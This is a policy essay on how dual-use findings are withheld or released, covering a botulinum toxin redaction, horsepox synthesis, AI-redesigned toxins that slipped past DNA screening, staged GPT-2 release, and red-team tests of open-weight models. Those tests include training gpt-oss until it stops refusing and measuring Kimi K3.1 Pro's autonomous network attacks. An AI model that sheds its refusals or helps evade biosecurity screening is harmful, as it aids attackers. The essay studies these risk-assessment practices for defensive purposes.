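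NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that the idea had been Arnon's. Internal emails that NPR obtained under California's public records law included a January 2013 letter in which George Korch, who wrote the correction, told Arnon that the government supported publishing the findings. The California department admitted its error and apologised. Arnon had asked the editors to make clear that no federal agency had recommended the redaction.

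Federal officials wanted the bacterium itself, so that they could test the country's stockpiled antitoxin against it. The CDC first asked for it in 2011, and several agencies asked again at a meeting with Arnon on 29 May 2012. That September Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at NIH, wrote to Arnon that he was close to giving up on what might be a serious gap in the nation's defences. The CDC finally received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

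Other scientists could not get the data either. Rummel asked for the sequence repeatedly, and says that Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained in a letter to the journal that without access to the strain or the data, nobody could judge whether type H was new. The editors answered that they had never meant to keep the information from reputable researchers and had expected Arnon to share it.

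Arnon was cautious partly because he worked for a public agency, so anyone could request the sequence under the state's records law. The bird flu plan had faced a similar legal problem. He urged the journal to print an editorial supporting him, partly in case such a request led to a legal dispute. He also worried about hackers, and told the editors that his team had deleted sensitive emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

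**How the sequence came out**

Neither Arnon nor the journal released the sequence. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determined it again from the strain and published it on 11 December 2014, fourteen months after the first papers, with Rummel as a co-author. *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014) gives preparedness for botulism outbreaks as its purpose and does not discuss whether the sequence was safe to release.

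The following June, Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory, told CIDRAP that the FDA scientists had known of her group's early results. Those results showed that antibodies against type A, one of the familiar toxins, neutralised the new one, which in her view made the sequence less risky to publish. An FDA policy analyst confirmed that the agency had consulted the CDC first.

Maslanka's group and colleagues at Wisconsin published their full results in June 2015. They found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked in mice and in cell cultures, and that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Maslanka guessed that the Californian team had reached a different answer because they had tested an older military antitoxin that had lost some of its strength.

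So the condition for release had been met before anyone announced it, and nobody had needed to develop a new treatment. The condition was sensible, but only a laboratory with the bacterium could check it, and the one team that had the bacterium did not share it for more than two years. If the CDC had received the strain when it first asked, it might have settled the question before the papers appeared, and the journal might have had no reason to redact them. It also helped that the FDA could act without the original team. Arnon's group published its own complete genome of the strain only in August 2021, in Dover, Barash and colleagues (2021), *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*, and still called the toxin type H.

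The California department told NPR, in *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), that it did not normally find agents that might matter to national security, and that it had chosen to move carefully because there was no immediate threat. This defence is more persuasive for leaving the sequence out of a journal than for keeping the strain from the CDC.

Paul Keim, by then a former chair of the NSABB, took a similar view in a commentary published alongside the 2015 results. He thought the redaction had worked, because it spread the warning without the dangerous detail. But he thought other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps before the first papers came out, and that it was unethical to hold up rival researchers for personal or commercial reasons. US rules on dangerous agents provided a way to send the strain to vetted laboratories, but no comparable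 arrangement existed for the sequence. Keim suggested either having a third party with no stake in the research hold such data or setting an end date for the restriction.

### Horsepox

A journal that declines a paper can do little to keep it from readers if another journal accepts it. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, from manufactured DNA. They presented the work as a route to a better vaccine. By August 2017 two leading journals had rejected the paper, according to Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017), which predicted, with the bird flu papers in mind, that it would probably appear somewhere in the end. *PLOS ONE* published it on 19 January 2018. (The rejections are not proof that those journals thought the paper dangerous. Leading journals turn down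 most of what they receive.)

*PLOS ONE*'s publisher had a standing policy on dual-use research and convened a committee of its own editors and outside experts to review the risk of publishing the horsepox paper. The committee considered in particular whether the paper contained new information that someone could misuse to make the smallpox virus. In a statement that appears in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), the publisher said the committee had found nothing new that specifically enabled this, because the team had used known methods that others had already applied to different viruses. The committee also saw a possible benefit for vaccines and unanimously favoured publication.

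Evans made the same defence in *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, telling CIDRAP that the paper described nothing people in the field did not already know. Some virologists agreed that it was no great technical advance. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research, said that it contained things he would not have known how to do. Noyce and Evans accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (October 2018) that their work was dual-use research of concern because of its bearing on smallpox.

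These positions differ mainly over what to compare the paper with, and less over the facts. The committee asked whether specialists already knew each part of the work. The critics were more concerned with how much a complete, step-by-step account would help a non-specialist, and Endy's remark is awkward for the publisher on that question. A reviewer who checks only for new techniques will tend to approve a paper even if it makes existing techniques much easier to use.

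The committee was also doing a job no government had done. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted that US dual-use rules did not cover the experiments because they took place in Canada and a private company funded them. Even a federally funded American laboratory would probably have escaped those rules, because horsepox was not on the government's list of pathogens. Pandora Report's *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus 2018* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about biosecurity policies as written, but finds that a university's biosafety and ethics reviews would probably have caught the project. Those reviews deal mainly with accidents and how scientists conduct the work, so they might not have helped decide whether to publish.

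Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a risky step on their own, whether it gets taken depends on whoever is most optimistic about it, even if nearly everyone else would hold back. Lewis applied this to scientists choosing what to research, but it fits journals at least as well, because an author can keep submitting a paper until one accepts it. *PLOS ONE* may well have been right to publish the horsepox paper, but with enough journals to choose from, an author could probably have found another publisher if *PLOS ONE* had rejected it.

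### AI-designed proteins and the first tiered paper

The paper that came closest to what the NSABB had wanted in 2011 began at Microsoft. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They tested whether AI tools could redesign toxic proteins to get past the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order, and found a gap in the software. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz recounts that the team then worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to close it.

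The team borrowed the procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually keep it quiet until the software's makers have fixed it. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. In about July 2024 the team told the industry's international consortium, whose members could then install the improved software. The team released a preprint that December with many details left out, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

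This delay also had a condition, and a better one than in the type H case. The team could help meet it by working on the fixes and could test whether they worked, and no one had to wait for a rival laboratory to hand anything over.

**What to print**

The team spent much longer deciding what to publish than fixing the software. According to Wittmann, they wrote their first paper within a month and extended it within two, then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to include. At the 2023 workshop, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, had advised Horvitz not to circulate the study at all. The team later consulted government agencies and outside experts. Some wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others thought the possible harm was too great.

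*Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper *The Tech*, reports that *Science* rejected the team's first submission, an attempt at a compromise, because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz remembered the peer reviewers asking for some of the details his team had withheld. In both accounts, the journal kept to the editors' 2003 promise that papers would be reproducible.

The paper left out the sensitive material, which was instead made available on request from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Horvitz believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

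**The tiers and the vetting**

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, explained in the podcast how the authors decided what to restrict. They asked what harm they feared from each kind of data, and whether making it public would change the risk at all. This is a marginal-risk test, and it led them to publish more than they had in the preprint. What remained fell into three tiers, in rising order of concern:

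- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with the results of screening them
- the software that the team had used

Anyone who wants the restricted material gives IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Alexanian said the process started from the assumption that most researchers should get access, and focused on reasons to refuse someone. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why. IBBIS gives its reasons to those it refuses, and they can reply.

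Microsoft also gave IBBIS, a nonprofit, an endowment to store the material and run the scheme indefinitely. Horvitz modelled this on a long-running study of AI at Stanford that has funding for as long as the university exists. The arrangement allows for releasing material once its risk has fallen, and for handing everything to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

**Why this custodian existed**

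In 2012 no agency was willing to decide who should see the full bird flu papers. For the later *Science* paper, IBBIS agreed to decide who could see the withheld material, and it had the money and was ready when the paper came out. *Science* could therefore withhold part of the work and still let approved readers check it.

Microsoft's team also had an easier job. It needed the agreement of one journal and one nonprofit, while the bird flu scheme needed several governments to agree on who could see the data. A private body is also less likely than a public laboratory to have to hand over its files under a freedom-of-information law. The fixes were already in place, so nobody's safety depended on getting the details quickly, whereas the bird flu data were supposed to help surveillance teams in many countries. Microsoft's arrangement shows that a custodian can work, but it is weaker evidence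 that officials could have set one up for the bird flu papers in the four months they had.

IBBIS is also not quite the disinterested third party that Keim had in mind, because one of its staff co-wrote the paper and it receives money from the company that led the research. Its incentives seem fairly harmless, since it has no obvious reason to keep out rival scientists, but a journal copying this arrangement might prefer a custodian that had no part in the work.

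It is unclear how much danger the scheme prevents. No one made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so no one knows how many would be toxic. The AI tools behind the study were already public, and Alexanian claimed only that the restricted material might help someone who wanted to do harm. The material may also matter less with time. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part, noted that the AI tools in the study were two years old when it appeared, and wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months. The scheme allows for later release, which could deal with this, although "when risks subside" is a vaguer test than whether an antitoxin works.

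Alexanian described the scheme as a pilot and said that IBBIS was already talking to other groups about tiers for their own data. Some later proposals apply similar controls before anyone writes a paper. Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describes how developers could limit who uses the tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes controlling the data used to train such tools, with rules for newly created pathogen data, on the grounds that computing power and coding skill are now too widespread to be good points of control.

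## GPT-2 in 2019: smaller models first, the largest last

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had built the model in four sizes but released only the smallest at first, and it did not release the largest until November. All four are tiny by current standards. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how a programmer could by then train the smallest from scratch at that price. The case still matters here because OpenAI had biosecurity in mind when it decided to wait, and because it published the evidence it gathered while waiting.

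Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the process, give the sizes as numbers of parameters:

| Size | Release | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | A technical paper |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Sample text from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 774 million | August 2019 | The report's first version |
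| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | A better detector, an updated report |

The last release came on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a few lines of text for a page or more, and on familiar topics about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing messages. People were already producing all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them much cheaper to produce.

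OpenAI withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but thought that withholding it would at first limit how many organisations could do so and give the AI field time to discuss the consequences. It mentioned biotechnology and computer security as fields that had long debated responsible publication.

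In its February announcement, OpenAI promised a further public discussion in six months, but not the release of the larger models. Shevlane observes in his Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, that this looked at first like a partial release. It became a staged release in May, when OpenAI published the second model and said larger ones would follow.

OpenAI also listed the factors it had weighed in May, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish something similar, signs of misuse, and demand for good uses. It set no threshold for any of them. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plan to release the largest model, but it did not say how bad the findings would have to be.

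### Did readers believe the text?

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the unreleased models. Two of the partners, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, studied whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first experiments, a person picked out the better outputs, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model and said results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

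A follow-up in October used stories that no one had hand-picked. Software generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model.

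The last step was too small to be statistically significant with 200 readers per model, though Kreps and McCain expected it to be significant with more readers. Nineteen readers gave the largest model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next size down. The averages don't show this difference, but it matters because someone who wants a few good fakes will use the best ones. The survey covered a single news item, and it asked whether people believed a story, not whether a disinformation campaign would change their minds.

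The small increase in score from the final step does not show whether the earlier releases were safe. The step from 355 to 774 million parameters had raised the score more than three times as much, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter model.

### Could anyone detect it?

By November OpenAI had a detector that recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, below the 99.9% or more that it had estimated in August a working system would need. The difference matters when few posts are machine-written. Suppose that one post in a hundred is, and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven flagged posts would be machine-written.

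The test conditions also favored the detector somewhat. Solaiman and colleagues used passages of roughly 350 words, and accuracy was lower on short texts, such as most spam and social media posts. An adversary could train the model further on a particular kind of writing. When OpenAI tried this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an older, weaker detection method dropped to 76%. Output from larger models was also harder to detect. A simple classifier caught 88% of unrestricted output from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% from the largest. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgment and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

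Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, another partner, trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing. The adapted models kept to the vocabulary and themes of their sources, and an existing detector missed most of their output. But the detector almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few hits on one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion. The study established that extremists could adapt GPT-2 if they had the skill. It did not examine whether any were trying to, or whether the propaganda would recruit anyone.

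The delay gave researchers time to train detectors. From May, they could download large samples of text from all four models, six months before anyone outside OpenAI's partnerships had the largest model's weights. But OpenAI released the 95% detector at the same time as the model whose text it was meant to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

### Was anyone misusing it?

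OpenAI monitored public websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no malicious code or large-scale misuse. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

This is decent evidence about amateurs but very little evidence about anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues say that criminal groups and governments are harder to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Until November, the monitoring could only detect misuse of the smaller models, so it could not show what people would do with the largest. The lack of observed misuse also doesn't show whether waiting prevented anything, because the record would look the same if nobody had wanted to misuse the model.

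### Two students and a copy each

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) wrote that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google provided most of the computing free through a research programme. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

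After talking with other researchers, he decided against it. By then OpenAI had helped him test the model, and it was much weaker than he had thought. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that it had a perplexity of 109 on one standard test, where GPT-2 scored 8.6. Perplexity is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. He also doubted that his model wrote as well as even the smallest GPT-2. He still kept the model private, partly because someone else might have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

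Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, got closer. In August, they and their colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their copy of the largest model had perplexity similar to the original's on most tests. They adapted code from Grover, a fake-news generator and detector built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google again supplied. They then published the weights, arguing that many others could do the same and that large models were the best available tool for detecting text from other large models.

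For at least two months before OpenAI's final release, anyone could download something close to the model it was withholding. The students had also rebuilt the training data. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, cites the Brown copy as proof that a skilled bad actor with enough computing power could have made one too. That is true, but needing $50,000 of computing and some patience would have stopped the people OpenAI had seen on the forums. The students' decision to publish was the important event for them because it removed both obstacles.

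Shevlane points out that staged release depended on other laboratories' restraint. Some did hold back. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model. Grover's developers withheld their larger models at first, and the company Hugging Face did not release some of its own. But one group publishing a full-size model was enough to end the arrangement, just as one willing journal is enough for an author to publish a paper.

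### How the copies affected the decision

OpenAI considered from the start that others might reproduce its models, and gave this more weight as the year went on. In May it justified releasing the second model partly by arguing that many others could already train something similar. In its November report, it wrote that keeping the largest model secret was no longer a valid strategy, because it had described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could rebuild the rest.

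By then other developers had released even larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay therefore seems to have been meant more to demonstrate the procedure than to contain a danger. The marginal risk of the largest model had fallen a good deal since February, only partly because of OpenAI's own research.

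### The objections of 2019

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes a field divided over the February decision. It cites the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

Those who thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger look mostly right about 2019. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, more or less conceded this. Clark used a saying from financial trading to argue that people can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong.

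The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to judge because it concerns motives. Whatever the motive, the publicity had a drawback. OpenAI believed that the forum discussions of misuse resulted from the media attention in February. The health department's attempt to stop the milk paper had similarly attracted coverage.

The complaint about independent checking was the strongest of the three. According to Shevlane, many researchers thought they were well placed to study GPT-2's risks and objected to being shut out. The Brown group could not tell whether it had filtered its data as OpenAI had, and wrote to GPT-2's creators several times without getting the details it needed. OpenAI responded by publishing the sample text and giving its partners access. The standard agreement required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and to get written approval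 before publishing. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, which is a reasonable limit, but it also decided what counted as a safety ground.

OpenAI's best reply to its critics was that it was practicing for more dangerous models. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate beliefs about how risky a model is from beliefs about what the field will need later, so someone could think GPT-2 harmless and still want the practice. But practicing on a fairly harmless model may lead people to take the next warning less seriously.

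### The Partnership on AI and the missing board

In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, hosted a discussion of publication norms. In June they started a project to study those norms, including staged release and reviews inside laboratories. The project had not published its conclusions by November, but some members were already trying out its ideas. Salesforce drew on them when it released a language model called CTRL, and Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a Partnership steering committee to help design a contest for detecting deepfakes.

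Negotiating a separate agreement with every partner had been slow, so OpenAI proposed vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms, as geneticists do when they share genomic data. Nobody had been able to set up a similar system for the bird flu papers in 2012. OpenAI also wanted laboratories to tell one another more about unpublished work, because it had mostly failed to find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2.

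The GPT-2 release was publication review in most respects. Whittlestone and Ovadya draw on practice in biology and computer security to sort the ways of releasing AI research by content, timing and distribution, as the NSABB had done for papers in 2007. OpenAI limited content by leaving out the training code and most of the data, and varied distribution by giving partners early access. It relied most on timing, releasing the smaller models first and the largest last.

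The GPT-2 release had no outside reviewer. OpenAI built the model, chose who would study it and decided when the evidence was good enough. The NSABB could only advise, but its members had not written the papers they judged. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that biology and computer security had established institutions for such decisions. They argued that AI needed them too, partly so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to withhold their advances.

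## Llama, gpt-oss and Kimi: families with public weights

By the end of 2019 anyone could download all four sizes of GPT-2, and OpenAI could no longer control how people used them. A developer that plans from the start to publish weights can still limit the release. It can hold back one size of model, publish a weaker model while keeping stronger ones on its own servers, or remove something from a model before publishing it. It can also give the weights only to people it approves, though this works only if none of them shares a copy.

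Other people can alter any model whose weights a developer releases. They can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests or gets better at a dangerous task. The developer therefore has to judge what others could turn the model into, as well as what it can do at release.

### Meta's missing 34-billion-parameter model

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum, and copies spread.

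Meta's vetting controlled who received the first copies of the Llama weights, but not who received later copies. The plan to share the full bird flu papers with selected scientists had the same weakness.

In July 2023 Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses. Meta had trained models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters but left out the 34-billion one. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, explains in a footnote that Meta was delaying that model "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

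Meta released the 70-billion-parameter model but withheld the less powerful 34-billion one. Releasing the smaller model too would probably have added little risk unless it had a fault that the others lacked, which red-teaming might have found. Meta said it withheld the model because it had not finished checking it, and did not claim to have found it dangerous.

Meta never released the general-purpose Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters. But in August 2023, about five weeks after Llama 2 came out, it published Code Llama, a set of programming models made by training Llama 2 further on computer code. One of these had 34 billion parameters, and anyone could adapt it for conversation or other uses, so in practice Meta withheld a model of that size for about five weeks. Meta had more or less said it would release the general-purpose model after enough red-teaming, but outsiders could not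 tell whether that condition was ever met.

### What a hostile user could make of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The numbers in the names are approximate parameter counts in billions. OpenAI did not release the weights of more capable models, such as o3.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe how they assessed the larger gpt-oss model. They point out that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. An attacker can train the refusals away, so those figures are weak evidence about the worst case. OpenAI tried to produce the worst case itself. It trained a version that almost never refused, then two more to be as capable as possible, one at biology related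 to creating threats and the other at cybersecurity. It released none of these versions.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise, suitable training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This excludes the best-equipped governments and companies, which is reasonable because they would gain the least from someone else's weights.

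OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the tests were meant to answer:

- Could such an attacker bring the model up to the "High" capability level for biology and chemistry, or for cybersecurity? OpenAI defines these levels in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get without it.
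- Would the release significantly advance what open models could already do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both.

In biology, the extra training raised the scores a good deal, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered model still scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading Chinese open model.

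In cybersecurity the extra training barely helped. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the exercises on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. This was reassuring in 2025 but unlikely to remain so for long, because every developer of AI agents was trying to fix those weaknesses for commercial reasons, and a model that got better at long programming tasks would probably get better at hacking too.

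### The comparison as a release criterion

OpenAI used the comparison with o3 to check gpt-oss against a fixed limit. It had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so if even the altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, gpt-oss was presumably below that level too. The comparison with other open models tested marginal risk, meaning the risk gpt-oss would add to that from models already available. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are out.

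OpenAI's baseline for the marginal risk of gpt-oss changed during its evaluation. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when Alibaba and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released them partway through. According to OpenAI, these two models were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the state of the art in biology. Alibaba and Moonshot AI had thus made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify, as other developers had done with the largest GPT-2.

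Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small additions to risk can build up over many releases. OpenAI's ceiling limits absolute risk, at least on paper, since a model above the High level would fail the first question no matter how many rivals had already published something similar.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss after hostile training with rival models more or less as released. This unequal treatment strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because the rivals would probably have scored higher with the same training, and gpt-oss would have added less.

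The gpt-oss models were easier to run than their open rivals, which was a reason for caution. The larger one runs on a single high-end chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the rivals were much bigger. Two models with the same score may not carry the same risk if far more people can run and retrain one of them. Wallace and colleagues concede that they counted only test scores and that such factors could matter. They also say that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. In their words, the results "contributed to" the decision, but OpenAI did not treat a passing score as automatic approval.

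This release had more outside scrutiny than GPT-2's. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. OpenAI had earlier shown a draft and some unpublished details to SecureBio, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Some changes were substantial, such as a new test that the model could not have seen during training. But they reviewed the method and had no vote on the release, and SecureBio had helped run some of the tests.

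OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned by filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount used from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggested that if removing biology data made little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back. They had not tested this, and elsewhere they list retraining on the filtered documents as something that might make the model more dangerous.

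### Moonshot removes the hacking material

Fourteen months later Moonshot made a more targeted cut. It launched Kimi K3, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability. They published their results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

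Moonshot trained K3 a great deal further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it in October, again as a hosted service first, with the weights to follow by 4 November. According to Moonshot's account, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the extra training. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in the later training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

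Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test in which a model has to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws and gets three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
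| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is closer to redaction than to withholding. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 entirely, whereas Moonshot published all of K3.1 Pro with one kind of content removed from its training data. The NSABB had proposed something similar for the bird flu papers, which would have been published without their methods and data. The version of K3.1 Pro trained on everything corresponds to the full manuscript.

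Even so, the model kept most of its hacking ability. A model that is very good at programming can presumably work out a lot of what Moonshot removed, much as a flu expert could have filled the gaps in a redacted paper.

The comparison version suggests that people who trained the missing material back in would gain about nine or ten points on this test. The gain is small only because the removal had taken so little away. The figure also comes from Moonshot's own training, and a specialist who set out to build a hacking model might do better. OpenAI had tried to find how far such training could take gpt-oss, whereas Moonshot's published scores describe the model as released.

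### How much hacking ability remained

The extra training had raised the score by about 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed about a sixth of that gain. The most favourable description is that the model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Still, a model that exploits four out of five real flaws is capable. Maier praises the company for publishing the comparison but calls the result "more modest than the framing suggests".

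Outside testing also showed a large rise. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that K3 scored 41% and K3.1 Pro 64% on an index of cybersecurity skills from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57%, although it had beaten K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own test. Both rankings may be right, since the two tests measure different things. But the reversal weakens any argument that K3.1 Pro added little because a stronger open model was already available.

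On 8 December AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's closed model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details. On a small corporate network with standard protections, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their average performance was similar. Neither could break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

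The tests involved few attempts, and nobody was defending the networks. AISI did not test exploit writing, the skill Moonshot had measured, so its results cannot confirm or refute the 81%. They do show that removing the hacking material left a model that could carry out long attacks on its own. AISI used K3.1 Pro as released, without bypassing any safeguards, and the model refused none of the tasks.

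According to Maier, Moonshot's stated principle was that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot had not promised that K3.1 Pro would be harmless, but it said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that hacking abilities should spread gradually, and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. AISI's results are roughly consistent with the claim about closed models, since Mythos 5 was more than four months old when K3.1 Pro appeared and GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead of both.

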